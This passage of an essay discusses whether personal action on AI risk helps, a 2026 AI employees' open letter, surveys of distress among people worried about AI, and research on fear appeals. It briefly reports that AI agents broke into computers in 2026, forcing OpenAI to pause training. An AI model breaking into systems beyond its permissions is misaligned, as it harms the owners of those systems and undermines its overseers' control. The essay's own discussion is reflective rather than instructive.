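The figure of 0.1 points for a good president or a good law is only an illustration. If the true figure were a hundred times smaller, a message to Congress would save 0.037 lives, about as much as giving $190 to a charity that saves a life for $5,000. That would still be a good return on half an hour. So the content writer's despair about her lack of mathematics was misplaced, since none of the actions in the first four rows requires mathematics or much worry. A person can vote, write four letters a year and give some money in less time than she spent on forecasts each week.

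### Help that makes things worse

All these calculations hold only if the effort helps. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, Zvi Mowshowitz warns that people who go into AI to help usually end up working mainly on making AI systems more capable, which makes the situation worse. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks catastrophe is very likely unless people solve some extremely hard problems, so his warning isn't an excuse for doing nothing.

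Safety work can help companies build more powerful AI. Suppose a graduate joins an AI company to work on safety and finds a way to make a model follow instructions more reliably. This also makes the model more useful, so the company sells more of it and spends the money on a bigger one. She may still have done more good than harm, but she can't tell from her intentions. The title of a paper by Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, suggests a more general worry. Better equipment lets a climber get higher before falling. Similarly, if safety work lets companies build much more powerful systems before one fails, the failure could be worse.

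Talking about the danger can also backfire. *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* quotes a speaker who suggests that warnings about AI may have helped create DeepMind and OpenAI by convincing ambitious people that the technology was important. The speaker doesn't claim that this definitely happened or was clearly bad. In *Best arguments against worrying about AI risk?*, a commenter mentions, without endorsing, the fear that many newcomers could drown out the few people with the right talent for the problem.

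A little algebra shows how much this matters. If an action has a probability q of lowering the risk by some amount and otherwise raises it by the same amount, its expected effect is:

(2q − 1) × that amount

At q = 60%, only a fifth of the expected benefit is left. At 50% none is left, and at 40% the researcher who hoped to save 82,000 lives should expect to cause a net 16,400 deaths. Higher stakes don't change this, because they multiply the harm as much as the benefit. If the possible harm is three times as large as the possible benefit, q has to be above 75% for the work to be worth doing.

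Some longtermists argue that nearly everyone who cares most about the far future should work on AI, because they expect it to turn out either extremely well or extremely badly and therefore think it is hard to be neutral towards it. Those who can't do research could coach researchers, design websites, go into politics or write realistic fiction about AI. The argument does show that AI will probably affect whatever a person cares about, but not that every career affects AI. A midwife's work makes almost no difference to it, which is better than making the danger worse. The advice is also less demanding than it sounds, since its defenders accept that people may do something else for personal reasons.

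Mowshowitz doesn't advise people to give up either, only to consider carefully whether they are fooling themselves. He thinks working on AI capabilities, or directly funding that work, is about the worst thing a worried person could do, and he would avoid investing in any AI company that might be short of money. He thinks testing the limits of existing models generally helps, and he sees no reason to feel guilty about using them for everyday writing or coding. A commenter on *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* was stricter, proposing that anyone considering a career in the field should first be able to explain why safety work has done harm in the past and how they will avoid repeating it.

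Voting and writing letters carry less of this risk because they are small and easy to stop, but a letter in favour of a badly written law could still help it pass.

### What the employees' letter changed

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes it as a request for help building the tools to slow AI down if that ever becomes necessary. The letter doesn't ask anyone to slow down now. It says that the companies may be close to automating AI research, that no company or country wants to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the means to slow down together. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop those means.

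In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz counts 1,224 signatures and reproduces one observer's breakdown from the first evening, which used LinkedIn's figures for the size of each workforce.

| Company | Signatures | Share of employees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

Anthropic's chief executive signed the letter, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it, which makes it harder to say what the employees achieved. When an unwilling employer gives in to a staff petition, the petition probably contributed, but OpenAI and Anthropic could support this letter without immediately giving anything up. Another letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asked for a bigger concession. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand people urged Google and OpenAI to resist military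 pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI, while both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept terms that Anthropic had refused.

The timing of "Pacing the Frontier" also makes the question harder to answer. OpenAI had disclosed the break-in by its agents only a week before the letter. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the breach had forced the company to pause its own training, and that AI development might have to be paced to give society time to adapt. The breach is enough to explain the pause without the letter, and it may also explain many of the signatures.

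Some well-informed readers did become more hopeful. Daniel Kokotajlo raised his estimate of the chance that governments and companies would choose a safer path, largely because of the letter, though he stressed that his numbers were guesses. Mowshowitz became more hopeful partly because he expected the letter to have an effect and partly because he hadn't known it could get so much support. Only the first of Mowshowitz's reasons involves the letter changing anything, since the second is that it showed him the situation was already better than he had thought.

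Soares thought the letter was too soft. He says experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90%, and that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it immediately. Mowshowitz replies that the wording was deliberately vague, because a blunter letter would have had fewer signatures and fewer famous ones. He is probably right about the signatures, but the vague wording means a politician can agree with every sentence and still do very little.

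Laws are firmer evidence that public action can succeed, though it is just as hard to tell who deserves the credit. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In 2025 the US Congress considered a ten-year moratorium that would have blocked states from regulating AI. PauseAI US, Elmore's organisation, was among the groups that asked supporters to object, and the Senate removed the proposal by 99 votes to 1. No single senator's vote or supporter's letter was decisive, but the letters may still have mattered collectively, because senators often decide how to vote after hearing from many people.

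Existing laws haven't settled the matter either. In September 2026 the New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter from the lead lawmakers behind what they call the three strongest state laws on frontier AI safety. They describe the summer's incidents as a "warning shot" and call on the companies to work together to prevent a catastrophe, which suggests they don't think their own laws are enough.

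### Doing your share

Robert O'Callahan, a programmer, writes in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that he signed the letter for "a very simple reason", that he agrees with it. He doesn't estimate what his name would add, and it would be hard to do so. Suppose, generously, that the letter lowered the risk of extinction by one in a thousand. Divided equally, the expected number of lives saved is about 6,700 for each signatory. But if the letter would have worked just as well with one fewer name, 1,223 in all, then O'Callahan's signature saved nobody, and neither did anyone else's.

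It seems wrong that 1,224 people could together save millions of lives while each of them did nothing. The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed a related puzzle in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Many wounded men are lying thirsty in a desert, and an equal number of people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart that will go out to them. Each pint gives each man perhaps one extra drop, which he won't notice. Parfit thought people should still pour in their water, because what they do together matters, not only the difference each one makes.

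On one view, someone can have a duty to join a collective effort however small their own effect is. People often explain voting this way. Barnett lists several reasons of this kind to vote, including civic duty and not wanting to be complicit in a government's wrongs, and notes that they would apply even if your vote had no chance of changing the result.

He finds that unsatisfying. Suppose you are one of three students entitled to vote on a change to your class. On your way in, the other two tell you that they have already voted, both the same way. They urge you to vote anyway, because it is your civic duty and you could share in a winning effort. Few people would blame you for going home. One can reply to Parfit's example in the same way. If the cart is already full, your pint will run over the side, and it is hard to see why you should still have to pour it in.

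This is a strong objection where the result is already known. Where it isn't, part of the reason for joining is that your contribution might be needed, so the duty still depends on its possible effects. Fairness gives a reason to contribute that doesn't depend on them. A passenger who rides a bus without paying won't stop it from running, but he takes advantage of everyone who bought a ticket. Someone who could easily help make AI safe but hopes other people will do it instead is in a similar position. 80,000 Hours adds that if every voter decided it wasn't worth working out how to vote, the whole electorate would be worse informed.

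Fairness also limits what a person owes. The passenger has to buy only their own ticket, even if others don't buy theirs. Singer would reject this limit, since he thinks people should give more when others give too little. Nobody can owe a fair share of an effort that does harm, so a person has to decide whether a campaign for a disputed policy, such as a pause in AI development, is likely to help before feeling obliged to join it.

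The content writer's fair share might be to vote, write to her representative when an AI bill comes up, and explain what she has learned to people who would rather hear it from her than from a researcher. She could do all this without knowing which of the thirty doctors was right.

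## What intense concern does to the people who have it

The content writer who compared forecasts of doom to thirty diagnoses said her worry had paralysed her. The student who came to believe in the danger on a gut level put off his exams and cared less about helping others. Intense concern can hurt someone badly, but two cases are too few to show how often it does. The closest evidence on that comes from people who work on such dangers for a living.

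### A survey of people who do the work

Before his June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Greenberg had his team survey people working on existential risk, factory farming and building the effective-altruist community. They asked whether the work was psychologically difficult, in what ways, and what had helped. About 60 to 110 people answered each question. Most were aged 25 to 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years. The results combine all three groups, though people have since quoted them as if they described AI safety researchers.

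Respondents chose from a list of difficulties, and the median person chose six.

| Difficulty | Share who chose it |
| --- | --- |
| Switching off from work | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome (secretly fearing you aren't good enough) | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Fear of death | 22% |

About half (52%) said these difficulties hurt their productivity at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Yet very few had a clinical disorder such as generalised anxiety disorder or major depression. This surprised Rodriguez, but Greenberg explained that those diagnoses cover particular patterns of symptoms, and that people can struggle a great deal without either.

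Greenberg's team surveyed 80 people who chose to take part. Even a random sample of that size would give the 45% figure a margin of error of about 11 points. If people who had considered leaving were twice as likely to answer as everyone else, their true share would be 29%. The 45% figure could also be too low, because the survey missed anyone who had already quit under the strain.

A bigger gap is that nobody asked people in other jobs the same questions. Plenty of junior doctors and trainee lawyers can't stop thinking about work in the evening either. The survey therefore can't show that people who work on catastrophes are worse off than other ambitious people their age, or that thinking about catastrophe is what harms them.

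### The danger or the job

When effective altruists discussed these results online, one sceptic from outside the field argued that they looked much like those from surveys of young academics. He granted that worry about extinction probably explains part of the distress. But he also thought this explanation was flattering, and that long hours, perfectionism, competition for status and uncertain careers might explain much of the rest.

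The academic figures are bad. In a 2020 *Nature* survey, 51% of postdoctoral researchers had considered leaving research because of work-related mental health concerns. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of depression, anxiety, and suicidal ideation among Ph.D. students* (Satinsky et al., 2021) pooled earlier studies and estimated that 24% of doctoral students had clinically significant symptoms of depression and 17% had clinically significant symptoms of anxiety. That 17% isn't comparable to the 54% in Greenberg's survey, because the students had to score above a threshold on a questionnaire, while Greenberg's respondents only had to tick a box.

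*Work organization and mental health problems in PhD students* (Levecque and colleagues, 2017) includes a comparison group, which Greenberg's survey lacks. Among 3,659 doctoral students in Flanders, about a third were at risk of a common psychiatric disorder, more than twice the rate among other highly educated people. Heavy demands, little control over the work and conflict between work and family were all associated with higher risk. So ordinary working conditions seem able to cause this much distress even when nobody's survival is at stake.

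Someone who works in mental health drew the opposite conclusion from the similar distress in academia and AI safety. Academics have poor pay, too few permanent posts and little job security, whereas AI safety is comparatively well funded. If people in AI safety are just as distressed without those problems, something else must be distressing them, and the obvious candidate is the subject they work on.

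The sceptic replied that the field is well funded but its jobs aren't secure. One estimate put the number of full-time jobs at AI safety organisations at about 1,100 in 2025, while people who run training programmes expected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowships in 2026. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, since the first is for jobs at a given moment and the second is for places over a year. Many of the fellowships last only about three months, and then the researcher has to apply for something else. One well-known programme has recently accepted only 4–7% of applicants, so the field seems to have pressures like academia's.

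The sceptic has the stronger argument, but the two causes are hard to separate. One researcher might overwork because she fears extinction within five years, and her colleague because his fellowship ends in March. Rodriguez recognises both kinds of motive in herself. She used to think she worked so hard purely to do good, but on reflection she also wants people to admire her and her manager to think well of her. Greenberg adds that people in a community that values hard work can end up competing over who can push themselves hardest.

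Researchers could learn more by comparing groups that share one possible cause of strain, such as job insecurity or the prospect of extinction, but differ in the other. If AI safety researchers with permanent jobs slept as badly as those on short fellowships, insecurity would be a poor explanation. If people working on factory farming reported as much strain as those working on AI, it would be hard to blame the prospect of extinction. The low figure for fear of death is already weak evidence that extinction is not the main direct cause, though a mother might fear for her children without ticking that box.

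### What people gain

Rodriguez remembers feeling a high when she first became convinced that the danger was real. She felt she had learned something important that few people took seriously, and that she had a chance to help. She also enjoyed the ideas themselves, almost like a good science-fiction novel. She finds this slightly embarrassing, but therapists who treat people in the field told her it is common.

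Greenberg thinks the danger attracts people because it gives them something meaningful to work on, connects them to others who share their ideas, and makes them feel they have special knowledge about the fate of the world. That feeling is the sort of flattery that made Cegłowski suspicious.

The benefit of company is easier to trust. One engineer from another safety-critical industry recalled working groups in which people from rival firms met regularly to solve shared problems. The groups weren't set up for emotional support, but he stopped feeling alone with a difficult problem. Marta, the chemistry teacher, might get something similar from her weekly evening of campaigning, but she wouldn't get it from reading forecasts by herself.

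According to the therapists Rodriguez consulted, the early high can give way to a constant low-grade sense of emergency, in which people check the news compulsively and feel unable to slow down. One person wrote about staying calm for years by collecting reasons why language models would never become superintelligent, then having nightmares once those reasons no longer felt convincing.

We have percentages for the harms of this work but mostly personal testimony for its benefits, which makes the harms look better established than they may be. The same person can also experience both, because finding great meaning in her work gives her more reason to lie awake over it. Persuading her that the work doesn't matter would remove the distress, but it would take the meaning with it and leave her worse off.

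### What therapists hear

Candice Thompson, a therapist for more than 17 years, sees mostly high-achieving technology workers in Silicon Valley. She told the New York Times that she had "never seen an existential threat like this", according to The Week's *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat*. Her clients worry about their careers and the future of humanity.

Rachel Wood, a therapist in Colorado who studies the psychological effects of technology, recently asked a group of psychologists in Oregon whether their clients raised existential worries about AI. About half said yes, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *«اكتئاب الذكاء الاصطناعي» يتسرب إلى عيادات العلاج النفسي*, an Arabic article on "AI depression", reports. That sounds like a great many worried clients, but it needn't be. If each therapist sees 30 clients, and each client has a 2.3% chance of raising the subject, the chance that a therapist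 hears about it at least once is:

1 − (1 − 0.023)^30 ≈ 50%

"Existential" is also ambiguous, since it can refer to the end of human existence or to someone's doubts about the point of their own. Wood says her clients grieve over how fast and irreversibly the world is changing, and many people whose tasks AI has taken over ask what value they have to offer. Elaine Ryan, a psychologist in Ireland, keeps hearing the question "Where do I fit now?", according to Futurism's *People Being Replaced by AI Are Suffering a Deep Sense of Worthlessness*. In Mediafax's *Munca în era AI*, a Romanian report, the New York psychologist Harvey Lieberman says he most often hears a fear of becoming useless. In Scientific American's *'AI Anxiety' Is on the Rise*, an artist who has drawn since preschool dreads going back to waiting tables.

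None of these people describes a fear of extinction. Even in the weeks after Coxon's resignation, the therapist Justin Matthews thought a lot of his clients' anxiety about AI had to do with the job market, according to CBS News' *How can people manage anxiety caused by artificial intelligence?* (2026). He and his wife, also a therapist, had both seen more clients anxious about AI.

But some people outside the industry also fear extinction. Asharq Al-Awsat describes a 32-year-old mother of three in New Hampshire who thought about AI almost nonstop for several days. She had been reading the latest predictions of doom, and had also learned that people were using AI to make sexual images of others without their consent. She has obsessive-compulsive disorder, and says her mind tricks her into believing that constant thinking will keep her safe. Her disorder probably prolonged her fear, though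 she was afraid of something real.

Milder unease is probably more common. In *‘I think I have AI anxiety’* (Blashki, 2026), a doctor at the University of Melbourne recalls a patient who used those words with a half-smile. The patient wasn't having panic attacks and didn't seem clinically anxious, only persistently unsettled. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan, 2026) suggests that public talk about AI can unsettle even people who never use it, by making them feel that everything is urgent because some vast change is about to begin. The paper offers this as a hypothesis, though it fits Valentine's account of his own years of alarm.

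### Polls and posts

Therapists see people who have sought help, so they can't say how common these fears are in the population. The therapy company Thriveworks found that roughly one in four Americans named AI as a source of anxiety, according to Boston 25 News' *Survey*. But the company has an interest in finding widespread anxiety, and people could just as easily have been thinking of privacy, jobs or fake videos as of extinction. The Pew survey is more reliable, but it asked about concern rather than anxiety.

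Reddit posts show what people complain about without being asked. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort through 5.7 million posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and identified 575,000 about harm from AI. They labelled 40,959 of these, about 7%, as anxiety and existential distress. That was about half of the posts on psychological harm, compared with 8,477 posts from people grieving for a chatbot companion that a company had changed or withdrawn.

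The label covers both people frightened by talk of extinction and people frightened for their careers. Rowe and colleagues gave another label, for actual and expected job losses, to 24,336 posts, but a post could carry both labels, so subtracting one count from the other doesn't isolate fear of extinction. The researchers also counted posts rather than people, and when they checked a sample, about three in ten of the posts the model had picked out weren't about harm from AI. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male and American.

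*Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) comes closer to isolating the fear. It draws on posts from two Reddit communities, one about the dangers of AI and the other for people who feel addicted to chatbots. Of the posts sorted by theme, 12.3% were mainly about existential risk or AI systems escaping control. Fear was concentrated in posts about control, autonomy and technical risk, while the addiction community wrote more about struggling to regulate their own behaviour. The 12.3% depends on how many posts came from each community, so we can learn little about the public from it. The link between loss of control and fear is more informative, although the program used to measure fear detects fearful words, which people can write without being frightened.

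How concern about AI affects people depends on what they fear. A translator who is afraid of losing her job can look at her savings, talk to clients and learn another trade, and if she loses the job she can start again. She can do almost none of this about human extinction. But she may find it much harder to stop thinking about her work, because the fear comes back every time a client asks for a lower price.

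### Fear of nuclear war

An earlier generation also grew up thinking a technology might kill everyone, and psychologists studied them at length. *American High School Seniors View the Military* (Jerald Bachman, 1983) reported that the share of boys in their last year of school who often worried about nuclear war rose from about 7% in the mid-1970s to about 31% in 1982, as US-Soviet relations worsened.

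Adults seem to have worried less. Susan Fiske reviewed many surveys in *People's Reactions to Nuclear War* (1987) and found that the typical American expected to die if there were a nuclear war, thought one fairly unlikely, and seldom worried about it. Most people in 2026 who give AI a 10% chance of causing extinction probably seldom worry about it either.

The psychiatrist Robert Coles doubted that children everywhere were afraid of nuclear weapons. In *The Moral Life of Children* (1986), he reported hearing the fear mostly from children of well-off parents who were worried about them too. Poorer children had more immediate worries. His interviews weren't a representative sample, but a therapist whose clients work in Silicon Valley doesn't see one either.

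Better evidence of harm comes from a Finnish study, *Fear of nuclear war increases the risk of common mental disorders among young adults* (Poikolainen et al., 2004), which questioned adolescents shortly before the 1991 Gulf War and followed them for five years. Those who had often feared nuclear war were more likely to have a disorder such as depression or anxiety as young adults. The study can't prove that the fear increased the risk, as its title claims, because an anxious temperament could cause both the fear and the later disorder. Still, frequent fear of this kind was a warning sign worth taking seriously.

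These studies are relevant because the feared outcome was similar. But nobody in 1982 doubted that the missiles existed or could destroy a city, whereas people still dispute whether AI could ever kill everyone. Another difference is that someone who fears AI may have to use a chatbot at work every day, which could keep reminding her of the danger or make the technology seem ordinary.

Fear of nuclear war faded when the Cold War ended, because the danger seemed to have fallen. It is encouraging that people recovered, but we can't infer from this how they would cope if the danger kept growing for twenty years.

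### Climate anxiety

Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at MIT, compares distress over AI to depression about climate change. In both cases, she says, people feel that something is deeply wrong and that nothing they do will help. Far more people have taken part in studies of climate anxiety than in any study of fear about AI.

In the best-known study, *Climate anxiety in children and young people and their beliefs about government responses to climate change*, Hickman and colleagues (2021) surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. About 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, and more than 45% said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives. Distress was greater among those who thought their governments had failed or betrayed them. The survey shares a weakness with Greenberg's because it relied on people to judge what was causing their difficulties. A student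 who sleeps badly may not be able to tell whether the cause is worry about the climate, her exams or both.

Fifty-six percent agreed that humanity is doomed. If they had all meant it as a forecast, they would be more pessimistic than nearly all the AI researchers in the AI Impacts surveys. Some probably did mean it that way, but others must have been expressing anger or sadness. People who say "we're all going to die" about AI may be doing the same, so a therapist would learn more by asking what they expect to happen next year.

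*Climate anxiety, wellbeing and pro-environmental action* (Ogunbode et al., 2022) used data from 12,246 people, mostly students, in 32 countries. People who were more anxious about climate change had worse mental wellbeing in 31 of the countries, which is unusually consistent for a result in psychology. The link between anxiety and action was less consistent. People who paid more attention to information about climate change were also more anxious. Ogunbode and colleagues surveyed each person only once, so they couldn't tell whether the information caused the anxiety, anxious people sought it out, or both.

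The link between dread and poor wellbeing probably holds for AI too, since it would be strange if it appeared almost everywhere for climate change but not for AI. The percentages don't carry over, though. Climate change is already flooding homes and ruining harvests, and scientists agree on its cause, so far more people worry about it. It is also gradual, so someone who fears it can still picture being 70 in a hotter and poorer world, while someone who fears extinction from AI may be unable to picture being 40.

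### Treating a fear that may be accurate

A psychotherapist who treats people in AI safety describes an anxious client (details changed) whose previous therapist treated her fear of AI as irrational. This made her more anxious, because now even her therapist didn't understand her. Greenberg's warning about reweighing the evidence applies to clients like her.

Medicine offers the best evidence on what might work instead. People who have recovered from cancer often fear that it will come back, and they may be right. In *Randomized Trial of ConquerFear* (2017), Butow and colleagues assigned 222 cancer survivors with high levels of this fear to either a new therapy or relaxation training. Therapists using the new method taught patients to notice a worry without following it, move their attention elsewhere, check their bodies for symptoms at a sensible rate, and plan around what they valued. They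 didn't try to persuade patients that they were safe. Fear fell more with the new therapy than with relaxation training, and the difference was still there six months later.

Tauber and colleagues pooled 23 controlled trials of such treatments in *Effect of Psychological Intervention on Fear of Cancer Recurrence* (2019). The average benefit was 0.33 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average treated patient ended up less afraid than about 63% of untreated ones, where 50% would mean no benefit. Therapies that changed how patients dealt with their thoughts did better (0.42) than those that mainly disputed the content of those thoughts (0.24). This supports Greenberg's warning, although patients in the second kind of therapy improved too.

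Some patients face something closer to what Yudkowsky expects. *The Effect of Group Psychosocial Support on Survival in Metastatic Breast Cancer* (Goodwin et al., 2001) reports on 235 women whose breast cancer had spread and was very likely to kill them. Women who joined a weekly therapy group, where they could talk openly about dying, had better mood and less pain than women who didn't. The groups most helped the women who were most distressed at the start, but they didn't help anyone live longer. So support from others can make people feel better even when their fear is accurate and their prospects stay the same.

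These patients feared for their own lives and had doctors to tell them about their chances. A person who fears extinction from AI can't have a doctor check for the danger, or take comfort in expecting her children to outlive her. Climate distress is more like this fear in that respect. In a Swedish trial of 60 people distressed about climate change, Lindhe and colleagues (2023) found that those given eight weeks of cognitive behavioural therapy over the internet were less depressed and stressed afterwards than those still on the waiting list. The result is promising at best, because the trial was small and didn't compare the therapy with another treatment.

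There is much less evidence on treating fear of AI itself. A charity that runs peer-led therapy groups for effective altruists says its earlier participants may have gained four to eight productive hours a week, but that figure comes from its own staff. Therapists interviewed by CBS News suggest reading less about AI and, when the chest tightens or breathing becomes difficult, naming five things you can see, four you can feel, and so on down to one you can taste. This advice is sensible and easy to try, but it might not help much if someone's dread has lasted a year.

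Until someone runs a trial, a person with this fear would do well to look for a therapist who won't argue about how likely an AI catastrophe is. Marta might get more help from learning what to do when the thought comes at four in the morning, and from telling the people at her weekly campaign meeting that she has been awake since then.

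## Whether alarm improves judgement and action

The distress that Greenberg's team and the therapists describe might be justified if frightened people were better at preventing a catastrophe. Greenberg thinks years of fear make them worse at it. Hans Jonas thought that people who felt no fear wouldn't notice what they were about to lose. Both views depend partly on how people behave, which psychologists have tested, though mostly with messages about smoking, vaccines and the climate.

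### Frightening people into action

A fear appeal is a message that stresses the harm people will suffer if they ignore its advice. Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, pooled experiments on 27,372 people, comparing those who saw a fear appeal with those who didn't. Fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. If responses follow a bell curve, the average person who saw a fear appeal was more persuaded than about 61% of those who didn't.

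The messages worked better when they also assured people that they could do what the message recommended, or that doing it would help. In one of the pooled experiments, an anti-smoking threat had no effect on smokers' intentions when it came with little such assurance (−0.01) and a large effect when it came with a lot (0.81). Few of the other experiments show a gap this wide, and some show the reverse. On average, messages without the assurance were less effective but didn't backfire. This supports Forlini's complaint about Coxon's post, which could frighten readers but gave them nothing to do.

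Fear appeals were also more effective at encouraging one-time actions than repeated ones. A frightening article may get a reader to write to her representative this week, but Elmore needs volunteers who will still come to protests in three years.

It doesn't follow that people should try to be afraid. The experiments varied how frightening the message was, and only 71 of the 248 samples included a measure of people's fear. People who already fear a danger may also gain little from more fear. *Scaring the Already Scared* (2009) describes an experiment on HIV in Namibia, where many people were already very afraid of the disease, and frightening messages made no clear difference to them.

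Changing people's behaviour is harder than changing their attitudes. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one study checked whether people then got vaccinated, and it found no difference. Fear can also strengthen false beliefs, as in an experiment described in *Misinformation lingers in memory*, where pictures of sick children meant to promote vaccination increased belief that vaccines cause autism.

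### Sharing a warning and doing the work

The largest test of a gloomy message was about climate change. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 interventions or to reading a literary passage. A "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change raised people's willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1%, more than any other intervention.

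The participants could then do a dull task, searching through numbers for particular combinations. The researchers paid for a real tree for every page completed, up to eight. No intervention got people to complete more pages than the literary passage did, and the gloomy message got them to complete fewer. The gloomy message also reduced support for climate policies among people who already had doubts about climate change.

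The interventions that reduced tree planting were also the ones that took longest, so people may have run out of time or patience. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time taken, five interventions increased tree planting, but the gloomy message wasn't among them. Some people may also have decided, after reading about a planetary disaster, that a few trees wouldn't help.

Still, the contrast between sharing and effort fits what happened in September 2026, when Coxon's warning reached a huge audience within a day. Sharing a post takes a few seconds, and the experiment gives no reason to expect that many who shared the warning will spend their evenings campaigning.

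Another large experiment, *A megastudy of behavioral interventions to catalyze public, political, and financial climate advocacy* (2025), found that advocacy did increase, by up to 10 percentage points, when Americans were told that acting together works and that taking part feels good. This was the most consistently effective message tested.

### Whether anxious people do more

Surveys can measure the fear people already feel, which most of these experiments didn't. In 24 of the 32 countries studied by Ogunbode and colleagues, people with more climate anxiety did more for the environment in their own lives, but they were more likely to be activists in only 12.

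Anger may be more useful than alarm. *From anger to action* (2021), a study of 5,483 Australians, linked anger about climate change to more activism and better mental health, and anxiety and depression about it to lower wellbeing. Fear seems most useful when everyone knows what to do. *Functional fear predicts public health compliance in the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020) found that people who were more afraid of the virus reported more handwashing and social distancing, and that their politics made no difference.

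These surveys can't show that the feeling caused the action. Marta, the chemistry teacher, was waking at four by the time she joined her campaign in January. A February survey would record her as both anxious and active, but it wouldn't show whether dread had made her join, whether the campaign meetings were feeding the dread, or whether Hubinger's post had led to both.

### Messages about AI

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about extinction had the least, in every demographic group. In a separate survey across five countries, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem.

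Trippenbach and colleagues give three reasons why messages about extinction fail. People avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate how fast things grow when they keep doubling, and they respond poorly to dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The first reason is doubtful. Many of the fear appeals in the 2015 review mentioned death explicitly, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no support for the predictions they drew from the same theory about death.

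The third reason is more plausible, and it suggests that the result could change. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, did affect public opinion, which Trippenbach and colleagues attribute to the millions of viewers who could remember bombed cities. They ran their test before Coxon's post and before AI systems broke into other people's computers in the summer of 2026. Extinction may seem less remote to the public now, but only a new test could show whether it does.

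The people who ran the test work in campaigning and advocacy, so they have relevant experience but also a strategy to recommend. They hope that concern about jobs and children will create demand for laws that also reduce the larger dangers. This might work, since people who care about AI for any reason may support outside inspections. But a campaign about jobs could also win money for retraining and leave the most powerful systems unregulated. Someone who mainly fears extinction but talks only about jobs may also lose people's trust when that fear becomes known.

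### Whether one worry crowds out another

In June 2023, the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*). Their complaint is easiest to defend if people can only worry so much, an idea psychologists call the finite pool of worry. If it is right, someone's worry about one danger should shrink as their worry about another grows. The psychologist Elke Weber used the idea to help explain why Americans worried less about climate change when they had more immediate problems.

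Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether this happens with AI. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed some participants five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw headlines about present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. In the first and third experiments, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and third, they rated how likely the outcomes were and how much those outcomes would matter.

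The headlines about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people considered more likely than extinction whatever they had read. There was some sign of distraction in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and the larger third experiment found a slight change in the opposite direction. The researchers had registered 69 predictions, and 69 tests of effects that didn't exist would produce three or four false positives at the usual 5% threshold.

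Reading about extinction probably doesn't make people indifferent to biased hiring software in the first few minutes afterwards. The experiments didn't test the effect of reading about extinction every night for a year.

*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention hypotheses* (Sisco and colleagues, 2023) used the pandemic to study a longer period. It found that people paid less attention to climate change as attention to COVID-19 rose, but didn't worry about it less. Reading about AI may well take time from something else, but people can apparently worry about AI and another threat at the same time.

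Scott Alexander doubts that people usually trade one worry for another. Hardly anyone says we should worry about today's smaller wars *instead of* nuclear war, or about pneumonia instead of a possible pandemic. If that is right, someone who says we should worry about other problems instead of extinction from AI may have already decided that the danger of extinction isn't real. They would do better to argue for that directly, because other problems don't make a real danger smaller.

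Some of his readers replied that people do talk this way. In early 2020, commentators told the public to worry about ordinary flu rather than a new virus that had infected only a few thousand people. Worries can also compete when they draw on the same scarce resource, such as a legislature's time for debate.

Survey experiments can't measure this kind of competition, because a participant can rate both extinction and biased software nine out of ten, while a legislative committee with one free afternoon has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the finding from Hoes and Gilardi as evidence about individuals, and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

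It is hard to establish whether talk of extinction has taken political attention from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this accusation into steps, one of which is that such talk causes hype and investment, which then distract people from present harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused the investment, and the investment made people more worried about extinction. But the paper grants that executives who resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves could distract from present harms.

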